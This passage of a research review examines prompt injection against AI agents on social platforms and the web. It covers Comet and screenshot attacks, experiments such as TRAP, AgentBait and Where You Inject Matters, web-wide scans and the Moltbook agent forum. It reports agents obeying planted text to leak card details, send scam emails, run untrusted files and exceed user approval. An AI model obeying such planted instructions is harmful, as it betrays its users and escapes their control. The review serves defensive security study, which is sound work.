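After publication, further tests showed that Perplexity still had not fully stopped this kind of attack. Brave reported the problem again and added a note to the post.

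Brave competes with Perplexity, and it published a single staged attack with no success rate and no real victims. But one attack was enough to show that Comet, which had access to the user's other accounts, followed instructions in a comment. The first fix failed within a day. Willison (2025), in *Agentic Browser Security*, accepted the finding but doubted that current models could separate the user's instructions from the page, as Brave proposed. He strongly suspected that no agentic browser extension could be safe.

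### Text in screenshots

In October, Brave followed up with Chaikin and Sahib's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, which describes instructions hidden in an image, in a colour so close to the background that a person would hardly notice them. Comet lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it. When the user did so, the system extracted the faint text and passed it to the model with the question, and the model treated it as a command. A filter that checks only a page's text would have missed this because the words were in an image.

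The same post describes Fellou, a browser that showed some resistance to hidden instructions but treated visible ones as trusted input. Fellou sent a page's content to its model as soon as the user asked it to open the page, so the attack worked without the user asking for a summary.

Brave reported the screenshot problem to Perplexity on October 1, 2025, gave notice of publication the next day, and published on October 21. Its timeline lists no reply or fix, whereas its August timeline recorded a response from Perplexity within two days. Brave's last note on the August problem describes only a partial fix. Perplexity may have fixed both problems since then. Screenshots are more than a side feature of Comet, since the court in the Amazon case described its assistant as routinely taking screenshots of the browser view when a user asks it to shop.

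### When reading is enough

The students in the Indiana experiment had to follow a link and then type in a password, and they could have stopped at either point. Comet's user only clicked a button in their own browser, on a thread they had chosen to read, and had no second chance to stop. The usual advice about suspicious links would not have helped them.

What happens after an assistant reads a post depends on what else the assistant can do. Stelzer's post changed only the text of Grok's answer. An assistant that only answers questions can mislead its user, but the user still has to act on the bad advice, much as with a lure aimed at people. Comet acted on what it read, and the attacker gained, without a pause in which the user might have reconsidered.

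A model can also read text that people can't see or make out on the screen. The spoiler tag hid the instructions from people but not from Comet. The faint lettering was almost invisible to people, but the software could read it. Stelzer's instructions were visible on X, but in decorative characters that Willison at first mistook for a language such as Thai. Grok read them without trouble. Such lures probably last longer because people don't report or vote down what they can't read.

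Injected instructions can work even when they are visible. Fellou followed instructions that anyone could see, and few people read a long thread to the end. An agent may also read a comment in a language its author never used. According to Peec AI, between 40% and 73% of the Reddit citations in Google's AI products outside English-speaking markets lead to Reddit's machine translations.

Agents sometimes see less than people do. Tsai (2026) quotes Cole Kurashige, who observed that Reddit's current site loads a post without its comments unless the visitor's software can run JavaScript. An agent that reads Reddit through a simple page-fetching program would therefore miss a planted comment that an agent using a full browser would load.

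### Retrieval matters more than the feed

A lure for people needs the ranking system to spread it, while a lure for an agent needs a search to return it. Bertolo, who writes for a marketing agency, says the Reddit posts that AI systems cite have almost no engagement. In Stelzer's demonstration, an extreme case, a post that nobody else had seen could come up whenever a question contained the right word.

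Popularity still affects which comments some AI systems use. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) audited Reddit Answers with 10,000 questions based on real posts in 20 advice communities. They asked each question three times and collected the full threads behind the answers, which contained 14.68 million comments. They then compared the comments that Reddit Answers used with those it did not use. It strongly favoured comments that were already prominent and those that replied directly to the post. It also favoured formal comments and those that told the reader what to do over personal stories.

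Both findings can be true. A search may well return an obscure thread, and the assistant may then prefer the top comments within it. Goyal and colleagues could also see only which comments appeared in the answers. Their data would count a comment as passed over if the model read it but didn't quote it, even though an instruction in that comment could have affected the model.

Attackers can't fully predict what an AI agent will retrieve. When the researchers asked Reddit Answers the same question repeatedly, its answers varied, mostly because it had retrieved different material. After August 14, a comment planted on Reddit for ChatGPT to find would presumably have turned up in far fewer answers than a week earlier.

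People mostly click a link in a feed within the first day, but an agent's search can also return a thread that is years old. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a study of web pages in general, found that 65% of the pages with planted instructions had already contained them a year earlier. A blocklist that is too slow to protect most human victims might still protect many agents, if it could list a single comment and not just a website.

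### What a commenter can't control

A website's owner controls everything on it, including the colours, the images and the code that visitors never see. Brave's first post lists several ways to hide instructions on such a site. A Reddit commenter gets only a text box and the formatting the platform allows. They can't remove the replies around their comment, and a moderator can delete it. They also can't be sure the model will receive it, because an agent may pass on only part of the page, as Comet did.

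A small space can be enough for an attacker, though. *MUZZLE* (2026) presents an automated tool that tests web agents by looking for places on a site where an attacker could write something the agent will read. On a copy of an online forum, it found three: the title of a post, its body, and a reply. Text planted on the forum got the agent to hand over its user's name and password. On another test site, which tracked software issues, comments worked best, partly because any user can add one and they attract less scrutiny than a new issue.

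## Whether agents trust a post because of the platform it is on

An agent may obey a stranger's comment because it appears on a site the agent treats as reliable. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, drew this conclusion from an early experiment with a fake shop. The agent gave up test card details in all 10 trials when it came to the shop through a Reddit post, but in none of 10 when the researchers gave it the shop's link directly.

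The shop sold an invented luxury refrigerator, which real shoppers were unlikely to search for. The shop had its own domain, product specifications, a privacy notice and a form that asked for a card number and saved nothing. The researchers had put the card details in the agent's standing instructions. They started the agent on the Reddit post, so the 10 out of 10 result does not measure how often an agent would find such a post.

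All the counts come from an early version of Computer Use, Anthropic's tool for letting its Claude models operate a computer. A second agent, MultiOn, failed in similar ways in informal tests but went offline before the researchers began counting. Computer Use also failed 10 times out of 10 in two other tests that began with a Reddit post. In one, it downloaded and ran a file from a site the researchers had made to look suspicious. In the other, it sent emails from the user's account asking a parent for money or card details. Li and colleagues report a comparison with direct links only for the shop test.

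### What the ten trials can show

Even with so few trials, chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. Ten successes in ten trials give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 69% to 100% for the true success rate. The lower limit is the rate *p* at which a perfect run of ten would happen 2.5% of the time (*p*¹⁰ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.69). No successes in ten trials give an interval of 0% to 31%. If the ten successes had fallen at random among the 20 trials, they would all have landed in the same group about once in 92,000 attempts. But the researchers used the same post every time, so the intervals apply only to one agent and one Reddit post.

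It is much less clear whether trust in the platform caused the gap. The post told the agent to go to the shop and continue the user's request there, an instruction the agent never saw in the direct-link trials. An agent coming from Reddit had also already taken one step that the attacker wanted. To isolate the effect of the platform, the researchers would have needed to test the same post on an unknown blog and a Reddit post that contained only the link, but they report neither test.

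Another of their findings suggests that much of the posts' effect came from the instruction itself. They tried posts with images, different wordings and a specially created Reddit community, but the plainest posts, which just told the agent to visit the site and gave hardly any reason, worked best. An agent that judged posts by how credible they looked should have responded better to the elaborate ones.

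### The same text in different places

A better test keeps the instruction the same and changes only its location. *Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on eight models, most of them newer than the one in the Reddit experiment. The agents wrote code, handled office workflows, and used tools for email, banking and travel. The researchers counted only runs in which the agent had read the planted instruction.

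GPT-5.4 followed instructions in a project's README or to-do file 2.6 times as often as the same instructions in code or data files. An instruction to list every file in the project worked 86% of the time in the README and 30% of the time in a data file. An instruction to delete a system file did not work in any location.

Guo and colleagues call this the "trust region effect", but they acknowledge that they measured only behaviour, not trust directly. A README file exists to tell readers what to do, so an instruction there looks like part of the task, whereas one in the middle of a data file looks out of place. That would explain the result even if the agents made no judgement about who deserves trust. The results for the older GPT-4o also fit badly with trust in the ordinary sense. It followed instructions in web pages and customer reviews 55% to 64% of the time, compared with 13% to 50%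 for documents in the user's cloud drive. A cautious person would probably be warier of the reviews. GPT-4o also followed 51.2% of instructions at the end of a text and 39.5% of those at the start, although the source was the same.

Success can vary just as much within one social platform. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* includes an experiment on a copy of LinkedIn, in which an agent had to find out where a job candidate was allowed to work. The researchers planted text in four places and tried two versions of the user's request. Across three open-source models, the attack worked in 1% to 4% of cases from a random post in the feed, 7% to 9% from the candidate's own post, 20% to 29% from a recommendation, and 52% to 59% from the "About" section of the profile. LinkedIn's reputation was the same in all four places, so it can't explain these differences.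 The attack worked most often in the text where the agent would look for the answer.

In *Invisible Ink Threats* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, attacks worked in 43.2% of attempts on a Reddit-style forum, compared with 66.3% on the file-sharing service OwnCloud and 69.5% on the chat service RocketChat. The experimenters put each agent directly in front of the planted text, so difficulty finding it doesn't explain the forum's lower rate. They attribute that rate to the clutter of other threads and comments around the post. The platforms also differed in more than name, because on RocketChat a simulated expert talked the agent into the task. If agents do obey a post more because Reddit is well known, the effect was too small to show in these results.

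In tests by Guo and colleagues, three of the newest models (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5) followed the standard instruction between 0% and 2.6% of the time, depending on the type of task. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed it between 19.3% and 67.0% of the time. These rates apply to fixed, familiar wording. The researchers also trained a small model to write injections, which worked on GPT-5.4 in 10 of 30 tests, while three standard texts in the same places failed every time. The successful example imitated a message from the user, exploiting the same weakness that the research on role confusion found.

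### What the name of a source changes

Agents respond to a source's name when they choose between options. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search for products, hotels and academic papers. In one experiment, they took pairs of items that met the user's requirements equally well and swapped their source names without changing the titles or descriptions. Every model picked an item more often when it carried the name of a preferred source. The increase ranged from 2.5 to 64.7 percentage points, although the smallest increases could have been due to chance.

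A preferred source could also outweigh a better item. The researchers looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the model chose only one of them. The typical model chose the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a preferred source and the better one came from a source the model tended to avoid, but only 2% of the time when the sources were swapped. These preferences can depend on the subject. According to *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), models favour a computational linguistics conference for papers in that field and a computer vision conference for papers on vision.

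Picking a hotel because Booking.com lists it is very different from obeying a stranger's comment on the site. But the same bias could plausibly affect which thread an agent opens or which of two claims it passes on to its user.

AI models seem to trust social media posts less than government sources or newspapers. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting facts about invented people, places and products, and attributed each fact to a different kind of source. The models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and both of these to private individuals and social media users. Among social media accounts, they favoured those with more followers.

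Repetition overturned this ranking. When a claim from one social media account appeared twice, all 13 models favoured it over the government's version. When two accounts backed a claim that appeared only once, the models still favoured the government's version. Repeating the text therefore influenced the models more than adding a second supporter, which is worrying for comment threads, where people often quote and repeat each other. The models in this study are fairly old, and they answered multiple-choice questions about facts instead of acting on instructions. The experiment also varied usernames and follower counts, not platforms, so the models might treat a claim labelled as coming from Reddit differently.

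### Persuasion aimed at agents

The persuasive tricks that phishers use on people may also work on agents. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Bots Take the Bait*, call this kind of attack AgentBait. They tested five open-source frameworks for turning a language model into a web agent, all running GPT-4o. In 500 test tasks, they used deceptive pages to try to get the agents to grant needless permissions, download untrusted files, or give up personal or financial data. The attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time on average, with rates from 62.6% to 72.0% across the frameworks.

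TRAP used seven principles of persuasion from the psychologist Robert Cialdini and combined them with known tricks for manipulating language models. Its attacks worked in 25% of runs on average, from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. Five of its principles roughly match the cues on the AgentBait pages:

| Persuasive cue | Success in Wu and colleagues | Success in TRAP |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the task or an earlier step | 76.0% | 31.5% |
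| Authority or a trusted identity | 75.8% | 24.1% |
| Reward or a returned favour | 69.8% | 24.8% |
| Social proof | 65.2% | 31.9% |
| Urgency or scarcity | 62.6% | 24.1% |

The TRAP column shows each principle's successes divided by its 540 attempts. The sizes of the figures in the two columns can't be compared, because TRAP counts a single click as success and tested different models, but the order of the cues can. Social proof ranked first in one study and second to last in the other, while consistency was at or near the top in both.

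In TRAP, the form of the bait mattered more than the choice of persuasion principle. In a controlled comparison on a copy of Gmail, the same texts worked 46% to 66% of the time with a button, depending on the model, and 6% to 9% of the time with a link. Every attack in TRAP used a persuasion principle, so the study can't show how much persuasion adds.

As a control, Wu and colleagues removed words such as "official", "government" and "bank" from the pages that imitated trusted senders. The success rate fell by 14.3% on average, and by 30.8% for a framework called Agent-E. Words that suggest authority therefore helped, but most of the attacks worked without them.

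In a second control, agents had to register for a course, and the form ended with an extra, unsafe step. With no persuasive wording, they completed the step 55.0% of the time. The rate rose to 78.4% when the page presented the step as part of registering for that course, and fell to 48.4% when the page named a different course. Even when the page said the step was optional, the rate was 65.0%, higher than with no persuasive wording. Perhaps any mention of the right course made the step look relevant.

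The same paper presents a defence called Supervisor, which checks before a risky action whether the page contradicts what the user has told the agent and whether the action falls within the task. It cut the attack success rate by 78.1% on average, but tasks took 7.7% longer and the completion rate for ordinary tasks fell from 81.7% to 79.0%. Wu and colleagues did not test it against attackers who adapt to it. Their attack figures also come from GPT-4o, an old model. In the tests of location, GPT-4o followed 43.6% of the injections it read while using tools and GPT-5.6 followed none, so the AgentBait rates probably don't hold for the best current models.

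### An earlier agreement

Boots (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, tested two classic appeals with tighter controls, but only on one small model, Qwen3-4B. An agent had to prepare a short briefing with help from other agents. It first agreed to a limited task, such as drafting the briefing and having it checked. A hostile agent then proposed releasing the briefing externally, which the user had not approved.

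In each of 60 matched pairs, the hostile agent made the same proposal twice, once citing the earlier agreement as a reason to go ahead and once without citing it. The first agent requested the unauthorised release in 96.7% of cases when the agreement was cited and in 43.3% when it was not. In 32 pairs, it requested the release only when the agreement was cited, and the reverse happened in no pair. The agent still got the facts in the briefing right, so an accurate report did not show that it had stayed within its permissions.

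Psychologists call a similar effect in people the foot-in-the-door technique, in which someone who agrees to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a larger one. Boots's results only partly resemble it. With no earlier agreement, the agent requested the release in all 60 cases, so the agreement alone did not make it more compliant. Boots cautions that this comparison also changes the rest of the conversation. The main comparison is uncertain too, because the version without the appeal asked the agent to review the proposal on its merits, which may have made it more careful.

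Claimed authority had no visible effect, but the experiment was unlikely to reveal one. When evidence was missing, the agent never marked a claim as verified, whether or not the other agent claimed authority. This is weak evidence that the model resists such claims. When the user's approval was missing, the agent requested the release in 60 of 60 cases either way, so claimed authority could not have raised the rate.

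Telling the agent where each report had come from did not help either. When Boots did this, unauthorised requests rose from 47.5% to 76.25%. They fell to 15% when Boots instead gave the agent both checks of the evidence and instructions to check its permissions. Knowing who wrote a report does not tell the agent whether the user has approved the requested action.

### People and agents on the same pages

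Li and colleagues wrote that most people would easily recognise their attacks, but did not test any people. *DECEPTICON* (2025) describes an experiment in which people and agents attempted the same tasks on pages with dark patterns. These are designs, such as a pre-ticked box for a paid extra, that steer users into something they didn't intend. The 200 human participants used an ordinary browser, and nobody warned them about the dark patterns.

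| Pages | People misled | Agents misled |
|---|---|---|
| Generated for the test | 31.0% | over 70% |
| Collected from the web | 33.4% | over 70% |

A dark pattern does not have to contain instructions to an AI system, so this gap does not arise only because agents mistake a stranger's text for their user's. The agents date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

People's lower rate doesn't mean they saw through the deception. For *SusBench* (2025), researchers added dark patterns to websites and asked 29 participants about them afterwards. Four suspected the researchers, while twenty-five believed the patterns came from the websites, and several of these said they were used to such things on shopping sites. Some people may avoid a dark pattern out of habit, without recognising it as a trick.

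The rate for people is not fixed at a third, either. Most of the Indiana students who got a message in a friend's name fell for it. For agents, a mention of the task may work like the friend's name. When the TRAP researchers changed up to a fifth of an injection's wording so that it referred to the agent's task, its success rate rose from 3.3% to 18.6% on a copy of Google Calendar and from 6.7% to 16.7% on a copy of the food-delivery site DoorDash. They made these changes for only the two most vulnerable tasks, and the changes had little effect on GPT-5.

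### Starting on the attacker's task and finishing it

Success rates also depend on how far an agent has to go before a test counts it as hijacked. Wu and colleagues quote attack success rates of 16% to 86% from WASP, an earlier benchmark for web agents. Such a wide range is hard to interpret without separating agents that begin the attacker's task from agents that complete it.

The tests in this section measure attacks up to different points. TRAP stops at the click that takes the agent to the attacker's site, because the attacker controls everything the agent sees from then on. Boots counted requests for an unauthorised release, all of which his software blocked. In *LoginTrap* (2026), Guo, Zhang and colleagues followed agents further. On copied web pages in a test environment, agents running on four models opened a fake login page in 93% of tests on average and entered private test data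 there in 86%.

Some agents start on the attacker's task but lack the skill to finish it. *Where You Inject Matters* reports that GPT-4o had tried to carry out the attacker's instruction in 18% of the cases where it read the instruction and the attack failed. In TRAP, Llama 4 Maverick had a fairly low attack success rate of 17%, but it also completed only 22% of its ordinary tasks. In 639 of TRAP's 3,780 runs, agents encountered the planted text and then ran out of steps before finishing.

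Wu and colleagues saw the same thing when they moved their attacks from simple test pages to copies of 26 real websites. The success rate fell by 12.4%, mainly because agents clicked the wrong element, went to another site or crashed. When the researchers counted only successes and refusals, the attacks worked more than 70% of the time. A low success rate on a complicated forum may therefore be partly due to poor navigation, and that protection would disappear as agents get better at using websites.

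### Human weaknesses or structural ones

One of the two main explanations for why agents fall for persuasion is that they share human weaknesses because they learned from human writing. Their training text is full of people who defer to officials, follow the crowd and keep their promises, and a model that predicts such text well may come to act similarly. Schuster and colleagues think that models pick up people's judgements of credibility this way. The effect of repetition also fits this explanation, since people too rate a statement as more accurate when they have heard it before. Wu and colleagues attribute the influence of words like "official" to the large amount of authoritative material in training data.

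On the second explanation, agents fail for structural reasons, and their resemblance to people is superficial. The model tries to finish the task but doesn't reliably track who wrote what, so it can't reliably tell whether the next step is part of the task. An appeal to an earlier agreement would then work because it makes a new request look like a continuation of the task, rather than because the agent feels bound by a promise. Wu and colleagues lean this way overall, despite how they explain appeals to authority, and contrast the structural flaws of web agents with the psychological weaknesses of people.

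The structural explanation accounts better for how often agents comply without persuasion. In the course-registration test, agents completed the unsafe step more than half the time with no inducement. The explanation also fits the findings that plain Reddit posts worked best on Computer Use, that buttons worked better than links, and that instructions succeeded more often at the end of a text.

Models also differ from people in some details. Most of the models that Schuster and colleagues tested slightly preferred information from women, whereas earlier studies found that people consider men more credible. The gap between agents and people in DECEPTICON is weaker evidence of such differences, because agents could have the same weaknesses as people to a greater degree.

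But the structural explanation doesn't easily explain why single words matter. If agents acted only to finish the task, removing "government" from a page shouldn't have made Agent-E so much more careful, and a shop's name shouldn't have changed which of two equally suitable products a model chose.

An experiment by Song and colleagues suggests how such preferences can arise without any human prejudice to copy. They trained three small models on pairs of products in which one invented shop had the better product 80% of the time. Afterwards, the models chose that shop's product 70% to 75% of the time even when both products were equally good. No one had written about the shop before, so the models must have learned to treat its name as a sign of quality. A preference for Reddit could arise in the same way if useful answers in training often came from there, though none of the experiments described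 here show this.

The two explanations can both be partly right, but on this evidence the structural one seems to explain more of the failures, and social cues add to them. A clearer test would give people and agents the same unnecessary request, once with persuasive wording and once without. If agents often complied with the plain version and people rarely did, that would favour the structural explanation. If both groups refused the plain version and gave in to the same cues, it would be much more plausible that agents inherit human weaknesses.

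## What has been found on live platforms

Nearly all the published figures for live sites count attempts, meaning instructions that somebody has planted, whether or not any AI system reads them. An attempt is different from compliance, where a system obeys the instruction, and from a loss, where somebody loses money or is left exposed.

### Planted instructions on the open web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* reports the largest count. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and got 27,860 matches. More than half were false alarms, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. Two reviewers removed these, partly by hand and partly by grouping similar cases, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about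 eight pages per million.

Site operators had planted 80.6% of the injections. Another 17.6% were in material such as job advertisements that companies had placed on somebody else's site. Only 220, or 1.8%, came from comments and similar user posts, but these appeared on 81 of the 285 sites with injections. An operator can put the same line on every page of a site, while a commenter has to plant it one post at a time. Operators' injections averaged 54 per site, compared with fewer than three for users' injections.

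The 1.8% figure is weak evidence about the big social platforms. Common Crawl misses most pages behind a login and sites that block crawlers, as Reddit does. The search also missed injections in images, in most other languages and in unfamiliar wording. Nobody counted how many of the 1.2 billion pages allowed comments, so the study gives no rate for comment sections. The 220 cases are a minimum, and they show that people plant instructions in comments outside the laboratory.

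To study the aims, the researchers added 3,312 injections from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for servers. One injection could have several aims:

| Apparent aim | Injections (of 15,387) | Sites (of 2,042) |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
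| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal information | 13 | 10 |

Disruption is the most common category in the table, but much of it is probably defensive. The site totals overlap so much that at least 1,617 of the 2,042 sites must have had both disruptive and protective injections. A site owner who tells AI systems to answer with random numbers is more likely to be annoyed about scraping than trying to steal money. The 13 attempts to steal information made up less than 0.1 per cent of the total.

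About 70% of the injections were in places that a browser never displays and a commenter can't write to, such as the technical headers a server sends with a page. Almost 90% were invisible to people, counting those hidden by the page's design. The typical injection on the open web is therefore quite unlike anything a stranger could post in a comment thread.

The researchers also took 100 different injections they had found and tested whether models would follow them. They gave 13 models the pages in four formats and asked for a summary each time. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models did worst, following it in 8% of runs when given plain text, which removes the signs that an instruction was hidden. With the server's raw response, the rate across all models was 0.2%, but about a quarter of those runs ended in an error, mostly because the page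 was too long for the model. In six cases, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

GPT-5.4 and a ByteDance model together obeyed the injections in 5 of 800 runs. GPT-5.4 did far worse in the tests by Edelman and colleagues, in which planted text imitated its user, so the low rate here is probably due more to crude injections than to a safe model. Nearly all the injections told the model outright to drop its task, and 95% of them came from 54 templates, so they are easy to recognise. The models could only write a summary, so the tests don't show what an agent with access to email or a bank account would have done.

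### Signs of criminal interest

Google published a similar scan in April 2026, also based on Common Crawl. Its researchers searched for well-known phrases, used Gemini to judge whether each match belonged on the page, and checked the results by hand. They found many pranks, along with attempts to steer AI summaries, advertising aimed at chatbots, and instructions for AI systems to stay away. One site had text meant to lure AI readers to a page that never finishes loading.

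A small number of injections tried to steal data or to delete files on the computer of anyone using an AI assistant. Google judged these unsophisticated and thought most came from individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks. It found few signs of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

The number of malicious injections nevertheless rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no totals, so the rise could amount to a few dozen pages or several thousand. Google expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication because agents can now do more, which makes them more valuable targets.

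This scan also left out most social media. Google said that prompt injections had been found there and that it would cover them in a separate study. As of early December 2026, that study does not seem to have been published.

The security company Forcepoint published findings from live websites in the same week. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, some of the planted text was meant to obtain money. One example gave agents with payment functions full PayPal transaction details, and another directed them to a donation link on the payment service Stripe. A third, widely distributed text may have been a test of which AI systems were vulnerable.

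Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint thought that shared templates on several domains suggested organised tooling. Shared templates alone are weak evidence of that, because most injections across the open web came from a few templates, and many of those look like protests against scraping that site owners could have copied from one another.

More direct signs came in July, when Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. Buyers of a ready-made tool don't have to understand the method, just as phishers can buy a finished copy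 of a bank's login page.

These findings are evidence of intent. A payment instruction can sit on a page for years without any agent paying. The examples from Forcepoint and Zscaler were also on websites, not social platforms.

### Moltbook and its attack rates

Moltbook is the closest thing to a natural experiment with a social platform full of AI readers, because attackers and agents met there without researchers arranging it. It opened on January 28, 2026 as a Reddit-style forum where AI agents post, comment and vote while people watch. Many of its agents run on OpenClaw, an always-on assistant that owners can connect to their files, accounts and other tools. Following Moltbook's instructions, agents check the site every 30 minutes by default.

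It is a loose experiment because there was no similar platform without attacks to compare it with. An agent told to take part in a forum is also in a different position from one that opens a thread to answer its user's question.

Two of the published attack rates are far apart. Riegler and Gautam (2026), in *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, found prompt injection in 2.6% of posts from the first few days. Keane (2026), in *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found it in about 10% of a larger sample. Two further studies looked at attacks more generally: Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, and 10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*. The rates vary mostly because the definitions do:

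| Study | Sample | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | 228,684 posts | Malicious posts, such as scams, credential theft and harmful commands | 1.5% |
| Riegler and Gautam | 19,802 posts | Posts with instructions aimed at AI readers | 2.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 483,065 posts and comments | Seven types of attack, from planted commands to anti-human rhetoric | 3.3% |
| Keane | 137,014 posts and comments | Prompt injection, including changes of persona and embedded marketing | 10.1% |
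| 10a Labs | 228,684 posts | All harmful posts, including insults and manipulative rhetoric | 18.3% |

The label "prompt injection" covers different things even within this small group. Zhang and colleagues applied it to 3.7% of the attacks they flagged, or roughly 0.1% of everything on the site. Another 61.5% were commands for Moltbook's own software interface, posted in the hope that other agents would run them. Those are also instructions planted for an AI reader. Adding them raises the rate to about 2.1%, close to the figure from Riegler and Gautam, who collected the archive that Zhang and colleagues used.

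Keane searched for keywords that he had checked against 500 hand-reviewed items. In his first sample, 65% of the injections tried to make the reader adopt a new persona, a trick also used in attempts to get chatbots to break their rules. Another 17% were embedded marketing, which many researchers would call spam. Only 4% of the injections were direct commands to perform a task, which amounts to 168 of the 47,735 items in the sample. A strict definition of injection could therefore have given a rate below half a per cent for the same posts.

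The paper's arithmetic also has a problem. Keane gives the injection rate in the first sample as 18.85%, but the 4,209 injections he counted are 8.8% of 47,735. He attributes the fall from 18.85% to 10.07% to one prolific account that was active during the first collection, but his own counts show no fall.

Single accounts do affect these figures, though. The one Keane singled out had posted 1,137 of the 4,209 injections in the first sample, and removing it would lower the corrected rate from 8.8% to 6.6%. In the early posts that Riegler and Gautam studied, one account posted 60 of the 506 injections, almost all of them identical requests for votes and followers. Another wrote 17 of the 28 comments that contained commands to run. 10a Labs recorded a burst of about 5,000 posts in one minute. A sample that includes such a burst can give a very different rate from one taken the next day.

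Even the lower rates are thousands of times higher than the eight pages per million on the open web. Posts and pages are different units, and Moltbook had little moderation, but the gap is so large that the audience is probably part of the reason. People plant instructions for machines where they expect machines to read them, and most social platforms still have mainly human readers.

### What Moltbook's agents did with the posts

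Researchers at the security company Zenity tested compliance on the live Moltbook site. The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents* names them as Stav Cohen and Joao Donato. They published posts linking to their own page, which only recorded visits. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* reports that in less than a week the page logged over 1,600 visits from more than 1,000 internet addresses in over 70 countries.

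Opening a link is a mild form of compliance, like the click where TRAP's measurement ends. An agent that follows a link to learn more about a post may be doing just what its owner wants. Nobody knows how many agents read the posts, so an attack success rate can't be calculated from the visits. The number of internet addresses may also differ from the number of agents, because several agents can share an address and a single agent can change its address. Zenity Labs reports over 1,000 unique agents in its results but hundreds in its conclusions. Still, posts by strangers led many machines to contact a server that the strangers controlled, and the page could have held more harmful content.

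The researchers had first tested posts on their own agents, which ran on GPT-5.2 and Claude models. The agents mostly ignored posts that resembled standard prompt injections, and they skipped or downvoted posts that looked like spam. Posts that told a story or discussed how agents work did much better. This fits the idea that models resist injection mainly by recognising familiar attacks. Phishing lures likewise do better when they look like something the reader would open anyway.

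Getting the agents to see a post was the harder part. Cryptocurrency spam pushed new posts out of sight within minutes, while some old posts had stayed on the list of popular posts for more than 17 days. An agent that checks a feed sees only what is there at the time, so ranking matters for agents much as it does for people. The researchers also voted for their own posts to make them look credible. One post ended up with 35 votes, including 14 from the researchers, but they report no test of whether the votes helped.

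Other accounts then published their own versions of the posts. Zenity gives three examples but no count, so it is unclear how far the copies spread. If copying were common, an attacker would reach new readers without further effort, and deleting the original post would not remove the copies.

Real attackers went further than a harmless link. Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes an account that drew attention with an emotional post offering to reveal its owner's cryptocurrency key. The account's other posts contained instructions for building a tool that could transfer funds. The lure and the payload were therefore in separate places, as they usually are in phishing. Zenity had not verified whether any of the attacks it saw succeeded.

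Some agents commenting on the posts in this scheme explained how the attack worked and told other agents not to process the text. Commenters on another post pointed out that its author had called it popular to attract votes. Zhang and colleagues classified the replies to attacks across the site and found that 7.5% were warnings or reports, while 4.9% were compliant. Another 17.0% discussed the attack as a philosophical question, since many of the attack posts urged agents to free themselves from human control.

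Those percentages describe only what accounts wrote. An agent can obey an instruction without replying, or write an agreeable comment and do nothing else. Warnings appear below the post, so an agent that reads a thread from the top reaches the planted instruction before any warning. On a platform for people, a warning can still protect a reader who has seen the post but not yet clicked.

Votes are even harder to interpret, because high scores on Moltbook may reflect cheating more than the agents' preferences. Attack posts averaged a score of 309, compared with 51 for other posts, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the platform rewarded attacks. But the top post had 730,718 votes in a dataset with only 27,269 agents, and one widely discussed post described a flaw in the voting system and included code to exploit it.

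There is little evidence of losses. Zhang and colleagues found 572 strings that looked like API keys, which programs use as passwords. Some could be made up or no longer valid, and an agent can leak a key without anyone attacking it. The best-documented exposure involved Moltbook's database. According to Zenity, the database was open to outsiders, and anyone who found it could take control of the agents on the site without having to persuade them.

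### How many of the accounts were agents

Moltbook had around 1.5 million registered agents within days of launching, but the security company Wiz found that only about 17,000 people were behind them, an average of 88 accounts each. According to Fortune (2026), the site had no way to tell a real AI agent from an ordinary script. A researcher from the security company Tenable joined by posing as a bot and found mostly spam and scams.

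Owners could also dictate what their agents posted. Zenity notes that an OpenClaw agent will publish a text word for word if its owner asks. Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during working hours in North America and Europe, which suggests that people were running many of the agents interactively. About 13.7% of the accounts showed signs of coordination, such as numbered names or identical posts. The largest operation published the same cryptocurrency text 2,411 times under 136 names. *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, a Simula article citing the researchers behind the 2.6% figure, says that manipulative agents were following instructions to behave that way.

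This undermines the more dramatic reports of AI agents attacking each other. It matters less for the attack rates, since an instruction is equally dangerous to an AI agent that reads it whether a person or a machine wrote it. 10a Labs makes the same point about its own findings.

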